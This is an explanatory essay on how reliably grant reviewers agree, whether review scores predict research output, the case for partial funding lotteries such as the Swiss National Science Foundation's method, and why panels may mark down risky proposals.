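Thelwall and colleagues report that Jerrim and de Vries (2023) found a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers of about 4,000 social science proposals, assessed in the ordinary running of a British funding system. At that level it would take 16 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8. The largest dataset is Norwegian. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and could use about 89,000 of them. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at one health foundation to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Applications received between three and five reviews on average,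 which raised the reliability of the combined score to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

In recent years, a few funders have put the same proposals through two review procedures. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tried this in 2024 with 140 proposals for interdisciplinary work in the humanities and social sciences (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, *Applicants as reviewers*, 2026). In its usual procedure, staff discarded about half of the proposals, two members of an eight-person panel read each of the rest, and the panel discussed 42. In the other, called distributed peer review, the 323 applicants and co-applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and each proposal received about ten reviews. The panel chose 11 proposals and the applicants chose 10. Three proposals were on both lists, while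 random choice would have produced less than one shared proposal on average.

The two procedures used different kinds of reviewer, and staff had already removed some applications before the panel saw them, so this was not a strict repeat. But the applicants' choices would not have been very stable even if their own procedure had been repeated. When Butters and colleagues resampled the applicants' reviews 500 times and recalculated the ranking each time, an average of 5.5 of the original ten winners won again.

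Two panels at the Dutch Research Council (NWO) that saw the same proposals agreed better than chance, "but not by much", according to *Distributed Peer Review*, a commentary by Stafford, one of the Volkswagen researchers.

### Where the disagreement comes from

One possible source of disagreement is the scale itself. Pier's team counted the strengths and weaknesses that each reviewer listed and compared the counts with the scores. "Reviewers are internally very consistent", Pier said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, but different people turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores. Suppose two reviewers of the nerve-repair application each find four weaknesses, and one scores it 3 while the other scores it 5. They may hold the same opinion of the science, but the laboratory's chance of a grant depends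 on which of them reviews the application.

A funder can adjust scores for how strict or lenient each reviewer usually is, but when Hesselberg and colleagues tried this on the Norwegian scores, it reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers scored particular applications. A reviewer who was harsh on one proposal was not especially harsh on the next.

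In the Volkswagen trial, however, reviewers' general strictness mattered much more. Butters and colleagues attributed 20.0% of the variation in scores to differences between reviewers and only 8.9% to differences between proposals. By the Spearman-Brown formula, even ten such reviews have a combined reliability of about 0.49, the same as three reviews at UKRI. Many of the applicants had probably never scored a proposal before, and each saw only four or five, so they had little chance to learn what a typical one looked like, whereas some Norwegian reviewers scored more than a hundred. Adjusting for strictness would therefore help some funders more than others, but most of the disagreement would remain even at Volkswagen, where about 71% of the variation came from neither differences between proposals nor reviewers' general strictness.

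Training has a similar limit. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 professors of public health score short descriptions of proposals, after showing some of them a short video about NIH's scale. Those who watched it agreed more and made fewer mistakes in using the scale, whether they were experienced reviewers or novices. But the descriptions came from NIH's own scoring criteria, so each had a correct score, which real proposals do not have. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent Cochrane review, a systematic survey of medical evidence, that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training for grants and journals and no clear evidence that any method works.

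Another remedy is to have reviewers rate a proposal on separate criteria instead of giving it a single mark. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes tested this in 1995, while serving on an NIH committee, and found that reviewers were more consistent when they used separate criteria. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, NIH officials' reaction was "intensely negative". NIH's reviewers now do both, but the overall mark is the one that counts.

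Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers did, although the researchers had predicted the opposite before seeing the data. The difference is small, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also reports slightly worse agreement between pairs of reviewers with more expertise. Specialists may disagree more because they know more of the disputes in their field, or because funders send them the hardest cases. In Norway, reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less, so time and responsibility may improve agreement.

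Reviewers agree most about the applicants. In an experiment by Forscher and colleagues, three reviewers' marks for the investigator had a reliability of about 0.3, higher than for any other criterion. A funder would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on the significance of the research. Forscher and colleagues suggest that, when judging applicants, reviewers may just be counting past grants and prestigious papers, which is easy to do consistently whether or not it identifies good projects.

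An experiment at NWO supports this. In a competition for early-career awards of €800,000, half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others saw the CV and one paragraph about the research. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) reports that withholding the proposals made no detectable difference to the rankings. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and early-career awards are partly based on the applicant's promise. Still, if panellists rank applicants much the same with or without the full proposal, much of any agreement between them must come from the CV.

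### Whether discussion adds information

Independent scores leave out what reviewers learn from one another. In an NIH meeting, a reviewer who has missed the page about control animals can hear about it from a colleague and change her score. Defenders of panels therefore argue that studies of independent reviews understate the reliability of the panel's final judgment.

Scores move closer together after discussion. UKRI's panel members also agree with one another more than its outside reviewers do, with a mean correlation of 0.38 against 0.24, according to Thelwall and colleagues. But the panel members score a proposal after reading the same outside reviews, which may explain some of their agreement. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes independent reviewers, so it would overstate the value of adding more panel members.

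Agreement within a panel also differs from reliability. Suppose three readers give the nerve-repair application a 2, a 3 and a 4, and after discussion all three give it a 3. A second panel starts with a 4, a 5 and a 6 and settles on a 5. Discussion has removed the disagreement within each panel, but the panels' average scores are still two points apart. The application's outcome still depends on which panel reviews it, and the summary statement now describes each panel as unanimous.

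Researchers who have compared panels in this way have found little gain from discussion. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, note that earlier studies of larger panels, the best known by Fogelholm and colleagues, found that discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable. Pier's team had four mock panels score the same NIH applications on video, and looked for "score calibration talk", in which members comment on one another's scores or on what a given number ought to mean. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more, but the four panels agreed less with one another. A plausible explanation is that each panel worked out its own version of the scale as it went along.

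Discussion could still improve decisions by removing factual errors, even if it didn't make panels agree more with one another. It does change some decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which it moved 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line. If 20 of 100 proposals were funded, that would mean about five or six of the 20 grants went to different applicants, because each proposal that moves up pushes another down. The change was larger at one health funder, where only 13 of the top 25 proposals after the second phase of review had been in the top 25 after the first, according to *Peer review of health research funding proposals*. Patients and other non-scientists also took part there, and their opinions may have changed the ranking more than the discussion did.

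Erosheva and colleagues cite three earlier studies, including an analysis of NIH scores by Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), as showing that final scores tend to end up nearer to the worse of the early scores than to the better. This may be because a reviewer who has found a flaw can point to it, while one who admires an idea has less to show the others. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the discussion passed on useful information about real flaws or the panel merely deferred to its most confident critic.

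In the blog post *Beating the panel drum*, Median Watch calls the evidence for panels over independent reviewers "tepid" and doubts that the differences are worth the time and cost. That seems right for reliability, so NIH's decision to discuss only a third of its applications probably harms consistency less than its critics fear. The greater harm may be uncorrected mistakes, especially in the middle third, where nobody has to defend a critique in front of colleagues. To find out, NIH would have to send a sample of applications to two panels and compare their verdicts before and after discussion. That would be expensive, but many of the agency's sections already run overflow panels.

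### How much of the problem is range restriction

Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper because other scholars were citing Pier's zero as proof that peer review is arbitrary. They objected that all 25 of Pier's applications came from roughly the top 18%. A study of similar cases will find a weaker correlation than a study of all cases, an effect called range restriction. In the formula for r, choosing only good proposals makes τ² smaller, while the reviewers' idiosyncrasies, σ², stay about the same. So r falls towards zero even if the reviewers can easily tell good proposals from bad ones.

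Erosheva and colleagues tested how excluding weaker applications affects estimates of reviewer agreement. They started with two sets of scores that covered the full range of applications. One came from a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications to NIH from 2014 to 2016, scored by assigned reviewers before any discussion. The other came from 72 biomedical applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The reliability of a single review was 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at the institute, and for three reviewers it was 0.61 and 0.64. As the researchers excluded weaker applications, the estimate for a single review fell to zero once less than about 70% of the applications remained.

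The exact zeros are partly a result of how statisticians estimate τ². They compare the spread of proposals' average scores with the spread of scores within each proposal. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, the spread of the averages can come out too small by chance, and standard methods then give an estimate of exactly zero even though the true value is higher.

The reply answers the claim that reviewers score at random, but it is less clear that range restriction accounts for all of Pier's result. Erosheva and colleagues picked the top proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. This exaggerates the fall in agreement, because proposals with similar average scores will naturally show little variation between averages. Pier's applications had instead been picked by earlier panels. A rough calculation, assuming a bell curve and NIH's figure of 0.34, suggests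 that new reviewers of the top 18% would have a reliability of about 0.10 if those panels had ranked everything perfectly, and about 0.21 if the panels were only as reliable as three reviewers. Pier's confidence interval, which ends at 0.14, includes the first figure but not the second. Range restriction thus explains much of Pier's zero and could explain all of it. It explains less of Forscher's 0.08, since those applications ranged from excellent to mediocre, though all eventually led to a grant.

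In the Norwegian data, reviewers differed by the fewest points at the health foundation where a single review had the lowest reliability, 0.18. Nearly all the applications received similar scores, so even small differences of opinion were enough to change the ranking. Something similar may explain why Pina and colleagues found very high agreement among reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie programme, where most of the proposals were strong. If all the reviewers give nearly everything a high mark, they agree with one another but tell the funder little about which proposals are better.

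People also label the same figure differently. Erosheva and colleagues call 0.61 good, using a rule of thumb that applies the label to anything from 0.60 to 0.74. Hesselberg and colleagues use a convention in which good starts at 0.75, and conclude that scores from the funders they studied, with reliabilities up to 0.65, fall short of good. In practice, whether a reliability is high enough depends on what the funder uses the scores for.

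Reviewers agree more when separating hopeless proposals from promising ones than when choosing among the promising ones. In the NIH data, they distinguished more consistently among the weaker half of the applications than among the stronger half. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* set a hypothetical funding line and found that pairs of reviewers placed 81 to 82% of the poorer applications on the same side of it, but only 33 to 35% of the best. The position of the line accounts for some of that gap. On that scale, where 1 is the best, scores of 3 and 4 both reject a proposal, while scores of 1 and 2 fall on opposite sides of the line. Yet a funder that can pay for only one application in eight has to draw its line at the top, where it must choose among applications of similar quality. The overall figure of 0.61 comes largely from proposals that had no chance of a grant. The weaker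 agreement about the best proposals is one reason some funders have tried lotteries among those that reviewers judge good enough.

### Reviewers chosen to differ

The intraclass correlation counts every difference between reviewers as error, but a funder may want its reviewers to differ. A program officer might send the nerve-repair application to a neuroscientist and a statistician because she expects them to notice different things. If the neuroscientist is excited by the idea and the statistician finds the sample too small, their scores will be far apart, but the officer will know more than if two neuroscientists had both given it a 2. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that very high agreement could mean reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

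They also set a limit to this defence by comparing peer review to a thermometer. A patient can trust one whose readings differ by 0.3 °C, but not one whose readings differ by 3 °C, however good the reason. The limit matters most where the funder has not planned the differences in expertise. If every application went to one neuroscientist and one statistician, their scores might differ widely, but a second pair chosen in the same way should reach a similar average, so the funder's decisions would be stable. In practice, one application may get two specialists and a generalist while the next gets three generalists, depending on who accepted the invitation, so some of the difference between the applications' scores comes from the mix of reviewers. Diversity of expertise also cannot explain Pier's finding that reviewers give different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

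In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, Stephen Cole argued that low reliability comes from the nature of the research frontier, rather than from bias or the way agencies organise reviews. Grant proposals are about the frontier, where scientists in every discipline disagree because nobody yet knows which ideas will hold up. This would explain why a second set of reviewers in his study of NSF proposals disagreed about as much as the first, and why closer specialists do not agree more. It would also mean that better forms and training can bring only modest gains.

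Stafford suspects that reviewers apply different standards, some caring most about methods and others about impact. He thinks clearer instructions could reduce these differences a lot, but the Norwegian evidence doesn't justify that much optimism. He also writes that no number of extra reviews would have produced a stable ranking of the Volkswagen proposals. That is too pessimistic in theory, since under the Spearman-Brown formula reliability always rises as reviewers are added. But with the figures from that trial, it would take about 41 reviews per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.8, which is too many to make a practical difference to a funder.

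Even if a funder used 41 reviewers, the average score would hide how much they disagreed, which Cole's argument makes important. An NIH application that scores 1, 1 and 5 has the same average as one that scores 2, 2 and 3, although the first has two enthusiasts and a sceptic and the second has three reviewers who mildly approve. If scientists disagree most about the newest ideas, a funder that ranks by the average treats a contested idea and a safe one as equals. Discussion will also often have pulled the first application's scores towards the sceptic's before anyone calculates the average.

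## Whether review scores predict good research, and the case for lotteries

Funders care whether reviewers agree because they hope review scores track the value of the research. The validity of the scores is how closely they do so. NIH's mission is to improve health, so perfectly valid scores would rank its applications by how much each would contribute to health if funded.

A panel can agree and be wrong. Suppose all three readers of the nerve-repair application trained in laboratories that use its main technique, and all three give it a 2. The technique later works in a dish but not in living animals. Three other reviewers with the same training would also have given it a 2, so the score was reliable, but it did not help NIH predict whether nerves would heal.

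A panel's average score can also be useful when its reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviewers score one application 1, 3 and 5 and another 3, 5 and 7, a four-point spread on each. If applications that average 3 usually turn out better than those that average 5, the funder gains by following the averages, even though it would be unwise to follow any one reviewer.

Low reliability limits how well review scores can predict later outcomes, because part of each score is noise. In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and any later outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Three UKRI reviewers have a combined reliability of about 0.49, so the correlation can be at most 0.70. Adding reviewers raises this limit but doesn't correct mistakes they all share.

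### What a correct score would be

Thelwall and colleagues argue that no gold standard exists for testing whether review scores are valid. Experts disagree too much for their opinions to serve as one, and in fields with rival schools a proposal's score may depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. Judging proposals by their results would be unfair to reasonable ideas that failed for reasons nobody could control, such as a vaccine abandoned because of unexpected side effects.

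On one account, a reviewer is partly estimating how likely a project is to succeed and how much success would be worth. A single result cannot prove such an estimate wrong. If a reviewer thinks a vaccine has a one-in-five chance of working and gives it a top mark because it would save many lives, its failure is what she thought most likely. Her estimates could be checked only over many projects, by seeing whether about a fifth of those she rated at one in five succeeded. Reviewers at NIH and UKRI combine the chance of success and its value into one mark without stating the odds, so this check is impossible. Researchers instead test whether projects with better scores did better on average, by some outcome they can count.

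Citation and patent counts are poor measures of the value of research. Biologists cite more papers than mathematicians do, older papers have had longer to collect citations, and a treatment that saves lives may rest on a paper that few people cite. Patent counts leave out most basic research.

Rejected projects are harder to assess because researchers know their scores but seldom see their results. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2015 paper by Lindner and Nakamura, who concluded that a correlation between scores and citations among funded grants is not a valid test of the scores. Most projects that score below the funding line are never funded, the few exceptions are not a random sample, and funders often renegotiate a project after review. Following up rejected applicants doesn't solve the problem. A grant pays for students, equipment and time, so funded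 applicants should produce more than rejected ones even if the panel chose at random.

### What Li and Agha found

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest study of the question in 2015. They examined 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, leaving out rejected applications so that every project had received money. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work.

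A good score might predict citations even if reviewers had no insight into the proposals. If scientists at famous universities write more-cited papers, a panel could appear to choose well just by favoring those universities. Li and Agha therefore added controls in stages. They first compared only grants reviewed by the same study section in the same year, then controlled for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, and finally for experience, past NIH grants, university rank, gender and ethnicity. The table shows the change in output associated with a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points.

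| What the comparison allows for | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Same study section and year | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| All controls | −7.3% | −14.8% |

With all the controls, the worse score was also associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% and 14% fewer patents. So reviewers knew something that a count of the applicant's past achievements does not capture. They may not have learned it from the proposal, because in the Dutch experiment on early-career awards, panellists ranked applicants much the same whether or not they saw the full text. A neuroscientist reading a CV may know which papers changed the field and which were routine, and Li and Agha's controls could not fully account for that.

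The relationship was steepest among the best-scored grants. Grants near the zero percentile produced 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants at the 10th percentile, a difference about equal to the average number per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. The scores did not help screen out projects that led to little-cited papers.

Among the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, however, worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff had almost certainly funded these applications out of order, so in these rare cases they seem to have spotted promise that the panel missed. Ginther and Heggeness found the opposite for fellowships.

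### What Fang, Bowen and Casadevall found in the same data

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that Li and Agha's sample included many grants that would have no chance of being funded today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and found that percentile scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity.

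They also measured how well the percentile separated more productive grants from less productive ones, using the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grant from the more productive group has a better score than a randomly chosen grant from the less productive group. It would be 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect scores, and it was 0.54 for the NIH percentiles. If NIH could have funded only half of these grants and had chosen them by percentile, a grant in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

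Grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. The researchers concluded that the scores could not be used to distinguish between applications from the 3rd to the 20th percentile. They suggested that reviewers simply identify the top 20%, and that NIH then choose among those at random or by its own priorities.

### How both results can hold

Li and Agha measured how much the average result changes as scores get worse, while Fang and colleagues measured how well a score predicts the result of one grant. Citations vary so much that the average can change noticeably while individual predictions stay almost useless. The grants in Li and Agha's sample had an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A score ten points worse went with about 15% fewer citations, or roughly 43. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation,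 so scores give little help in predicting which of two grants will do better, but it adds up over thousands of grants.

Fang and colleagues also gave some weight to finding no significant difference between neighbouring percentiles, but their sample was probably too small to detect one. With about 4,900 grants at each percentile and a standard deviation of 574 citations, the difference between two neighbouring averages would have a standard error of about 12 citations, and they estimated the true difference at just under 10. They had better reason to doubt the slope itself. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines became stricter, so recent grants tended to have both better percentiles and more citations. Li and Agha's comparisons within a single year should remove most of that effect.

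In both studies, scores predicted good research best among the top-scored applications, which matters more now than it did in 2016. If DrugMonkey's estimate is right, NIH's effective funding cutoff in 2025 was near the 4th percentile, close to the range where scores seem to be predictive. The studies' data are old, though, and mostly predate the current 1-to-9 scale. NIH's proposal to put the top 25% of applications into one category would hide the distinctions best supported by the evidence.

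Smaller studies have mostly found weaker relationships. Wang's review of them includes a study of 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. In that study, percentile scores predicted which grants led to a top-tenth paper with an area under the curve of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Wang also cites a systematic review of 105 studies that described grant review as at best a weak predictor of later performance.

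The 2009 economic stimulus let the same institute fund 165 R01 grants that it would otherwise have rejected, alongside 458 that met the payline. This gave researchers a rare chance to compare the two groups. The extra grants were shorter and smaller, and their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others. This suggests that the institute was turning away work of similar quality just below the payline, though it does not prove that the two groups were equally good.

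### The argument for drawing lots

In a partial lottery, a funder uses peer review to decide the clear cases and chooses at random among some or all of the remaining proposals. Supporters point out that most funders receive more good proposals than they can pay for, so the cutoff falls among proposals that reviewers consider worth funding. Near the cutoff, scores differ by less than the reviewers' own inconsistency. When researchers repeatedly resampled the reviewers' scores for 2,705 Australian applications, 59% of the 620 funded projects sometimes lost their grants, and only 9% of all the applications won every time. A funder that follows the ranking is therefore already leaving much to chance near the cutoff, and Fang and Casadevall have called the result "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random".

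Panels spend much of their time ranking proposals near the funding line, because an argument can change the result there. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, quote the UK Metascience Unit, a government research unit, which expects panellists to argue less when they can "agree to disagree" and leave the choice to a lottery.

The ranking may also introduce bias. If nothing in two proposals shows which is better, reviewers must choose on some other basis, such as a familiar name or the opinion of the most senior person in the room, and neither can influence a lottery. So if the scores near the line really contain no information, a lottery there saves time and removes a source of unfairness without lowering the quality of the research funded.

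Li and Agha's results suggest that scores are slightly informative over a wide range, so a funder has to decide how close two proposals' scores must be before it stops trying to rank them.

### How the Swiss draw the zone

Many funders avoid this decision by setting a minimum standard and drawing lots among all the proposals that meet it. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, instead works out which proposals are too close to call. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. Several of them worked for the foundation, and they invited outsiders to criticise the method.

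Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6, where 6 is the best. A statistical model splits up each score much as Erosheva and colleagues' formula does, with an extra term for the assessor's usual strictness or generosity. From this the model estimates how probable it is that any one proposal is better than any other, and calculates an expected rank:

expected rank of proposal i = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal k, of the probability that k is at least as good as i

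Suppose proposal A competes with B and C. If B has a 30% chance of being better than A and C has a 10% chance, A's expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. A proposal that is clearly the best has an expected rank close to 1, and proposals the model can't distinguish have similar expected ranks.

The model also gives each proposal's rank a 50% credible interval, a range with an even chance of containing the true rank. The foundation places a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It funds proposals whose intervals lie wholly on the better side of the line, rejects those wholly on the other side, and enters those whose intervals cross the line into the lottery.

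Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. The medicine panel discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method would have funded the top five, rejected the bottom five and chosen two of the remaining four by lottery. The science and engineering panel would also have drawn two from four. The humanities, social science and biology panels would have had no draw, because a clear gap separated the proposals above and below the funding line. Across all five panels, chance would have decided 4 of 32 fellowships.

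The zone is this small because the researchers used a 50% interval. They call this "a political choice", made to keep the lottery groups small because lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval, the usual standard in science, would have put many more proposals in the draw. The method measures how uncertain each rank is, but the funder still has to choose how much uncertainty to accept before using a lottery.

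### What the trials have found

New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major funder to award grants by lottery. Since 2013, a panel has checked whether each idea submitted for its Explorer grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, is innovative and viable. The council then draws at random from those that pass until the money runs out. This year the scheme gave seven projects a total of just over NZ$1 million, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026).

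A draw also creates a fair comparison between winners and losers, because only luck separates them. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used this in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* to study the effect of the money itself, following 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Philip Clarke, a member of the research team, described the results on the website of HERC, Oxford's health economics research centre, as inconclusive on whether funding affects later output. The sample was small, and the trial was not designed to show whether a panel would have picked better projects than the draw.

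The Volkswagen Foundation came closer to testing that. Its "Experiment!" programme offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas in the natural and life sciences and engineering, and received more than 5,000 applications for 183 grants. From 2017 the foundation used jury selection and a lottery side by side. In the first such round, according to the foundation, staff shortlisted 119 of 594 anonymous applications. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into the lottery. Knoke explains in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that the foundation drew as many projects by lot as the jury had chosen.

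In both groups 60% of projects led to publications, and the groups had similar numbers of articles and patent applications. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, concluded that it had increased diversity without lowering quality. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The foundation made only 183 awards, so each group can have had at most about 90 projects, and a real gap of 14 percentage points between groups that small could easily go undetected. The jury's favourites were also entered in the draw, so some of them could have been picked that way. Checking whether projects published anything also can't show whether the jury was better at finding exceptional ones, which was the programme's purpose.

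Women's share of grants rose from one in six to one in four, in line with their share of applicants. Knoke attributes this to age. Postdocs did better under the draw than under the jury, and more of them are women.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run the largest trial. Since 2022 its Fellows have checked whether applications for its £10,000 grants meet a quality threshold, and a draw has then chosen among those that do. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders.

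Nearly all of that rise in awards came from the rise in applications. Asian researchers' share of awards was about 85% of their share of applications before the trial and about 89% during it, which is hardly a change given the rounding. This fits an earlier analysis by Barnett and Clarke. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reports that they found drawing lots would not have changed how awards in previous rounds were split by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. The lottery seems to have persuaded more people that applying was worthwhile. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know what the grants have produced.

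A large German funder has gone further by holding the draw before the review, so reviewers read only the winning proposals. *Lottery before peer review* estimates that this cost 68% less overall than a conventional procedure, and reports that the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%. A lottery used only to break ties after review would save much less, because most of the work in grant review is reading proposals. But a draw held first can eliminate an outstanding proposal before anyone reads it.

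### Objections

Even weakly predictive scores are better than none. Suppose NIH held a lottery among the top 20% of applications, as Fang and colleagues suggest, and could afford to fund half of them. The funded grants would have an average percentile of about 10, compared with about 5 if NIH funded the best-scored half. By Li and Agha's estimates, that difference amounts to about 8% of citations. Reviewers would already have scored the applications, so the lottery would avoid only the argument over the last places.

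Wang tested the same idea on papers rejected by a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. Among 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024, the papers with the best average scores were later cited more than the same number drawn at random. Papers differ from proposals because reviewers see the finished work. Wang also drew from all the rejected papers, however poor, while funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check, among which scores are less useful. Thelwall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems. Choosing by an AI's scores could in principle work better than a lottery, even if those scores agreed only modestly with experts' judgments.

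All this counts heavily against drawing lots among all proposals above a minimum standard, as the British Academy and New Zealand do. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this design may lead a funder to reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds. This objection is much weaker against the Swiss method, since little is lost by choosing at random between the sixth-ranked and ninth-ranked fellowship applications when their scores barely differ. The Swiss method is easier to defend for large grants, where a wrong choice is expensive, but for £10,000 grants careful ranking may cost more than it is worth.

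Other critics worry that lotteries will damage trust in funders. Sceptics at a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022 argued that scientific quality must remain the main criterion and that a draw risks making funding arbitrary. Applicants seem less troubled. Times Higher Education's *Lottery for research grants backed by New Zealand academics* (2020) reported that applicants to New Zealand's scheme favoured the lottery by about two to one, although Campus Morning Mail's *Research life's a lottery* notes that support was higher among those who had won. The Volkswagen survey covered only grantees, so it may also overstate applicants' support. The British Academy's chief executive has said that rejected applicants accept the result more readily under the new system, though independent confirmation would make this stronger evidence. Few people want a lottery without review, and most of Volkswagen's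 grantees thought it crucial that a jury had assessed their proposals first.

Dagmar Simon, who evaluated the Volkswagen programme, says that colleagues respected the lottery grants largely because the foundation has a high reputation. A grant won by lot from a lesser-known funder might count for less on a CV.

A lottery may also attract weak bids, since a mediocre proposal that meets the threshold has the same chance as an excellent one. The British Academy's 70% rise in applications shows that a draw can bring in many more applicants. About 60% have met the threshold in each round of the trial, so quality does not seem to have fallen as the scheme became better known. But Fellows must spend time checking the extra applications, and unless the Academy has increased the number of grants, each applicant's chance has fallen by about 40%.

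The threshold also depends on the reviewers whose judgment the lottery was meant to rely on less. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, eight proposals compete for two awards. One is clearly the best, and two others enter a draw for the second award, each with an even chance. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by one point, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to one in three. Using real scores from the Swiss foundation and two computer science conferences, Goldberg's group found that changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs.

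They propose a design in which the chance of an award rises linearly with the score, from a score that guarantees rejection to one that guarantees funding. In one of their examples, four proposals compete for two awards with chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. No single review can then change a proposal's chance by much, and better proposals still have better odds. Even the existing lottery designs are less abrupt than an ordinary funding line, where one point can decide whether a proposal is funded.

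A lottery cannot correct reviewers' prejudice in deciding who qualifies for it. All qualifying applicants have the same chance in the British Academy's draw, so if Asian researchers continue to win a smaller share of awards than of applications, and the gap is larger than chance would explain, the cause must lie in the Fellows' judgments of quality.

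## Why panels tend to mark down risky and novel proposals

Critics have long said that panels mark down unconventional ideas, which would also keep those ideas out of a lottery. Joshua Nicholson and John Ioannidis titled their 2012 *Nature* article "Conform and be funded". Experiments and funding records support part of this criticism, but critics tend to combine several things that researchers measure separately.

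### Novelty, risk and disagreement

A proposal is novel if it departs from earlier work, risky if it has a high chance of failing, and disputed if reviewers give it very different scores. People often use the three words interchangeably, but a proposal can be any one of these without being the others.

Novelty, risk and disagreement among reviewers do not always occur together. A laboratory that points a new kind of microscope at a well-understood tissue is doing something novel, but it will almost certainly get its pictures. A tenth attempt at a vaccine that has failed nine times is risky but not novel, and three reviewers may all think it has a one-in-ten chance and give it identical scores. Reviewers may also disagree about a project that is sure to work, because one thinks the answer is important and another thinks it is trivial.

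Nobody can tell from a proposal how likely the project is to fail, so researchers use novelty or disagreement among reviewers as a proxy for risk. A finding about one of these three may not hold for the other two.

### When caution becomes conservatism

A reviewer is conservative if she marks a proposal down for novelty or uncertainty by more than its expected value justifies. The expected value is the chance of success multiplied by what success would be worth.

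Suppose project A has a 90% chance of producing 1 unit of value, and project B has a 10% chance of producing 15 units. On average, A is worth 0.9 units and B is worth 1.5. If the funder asks its reviewers whether each project will work, they will prefer A.

A funder that backs many projects has little reason to share that preference. If it funds 20 projects like B, it has an 88% chance of at least one success and a 61% chance of at least two. Two successes would be worth 30 units, while 20 projects like A can produce at most 20. A small charity with money for only one grant may reasonably choose A, because B would leave it with nothing nine times out of ten.

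Rejecting a long shot is not conservative if the alternative has a higher expected value. If success in B were worth only 5 units, B's expected value would be 0.5, and reviewers would be right to prefer A. They would also be right if success in B were still worth 15 but had a 5% chance, for an expected value of 0.75. The two projects have equal expected value when B's chance of success is 6%. No reviewer can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance by reading a proposal, so a low mark for one long shot is very weak evidence of conservatism. To detect it, researchers have to compare how reviewers treat many proposals.

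### What averaging does to a divided proposal

Panels can also turn down unusual proposals because of how funders combine scores, even if no individual reviewer is conservative. Suppose a funder uses a scale like NIH's, where 1 is the best score, and supports proposals that average 2.5 or better. A proposal that gets 2, 2 and 3 from three reviewers averages 2.33 and is funded. Another that gets 1, 1 and 6 averages 2.67 and is rejected, although two of the three reviewers thought it exceptional.

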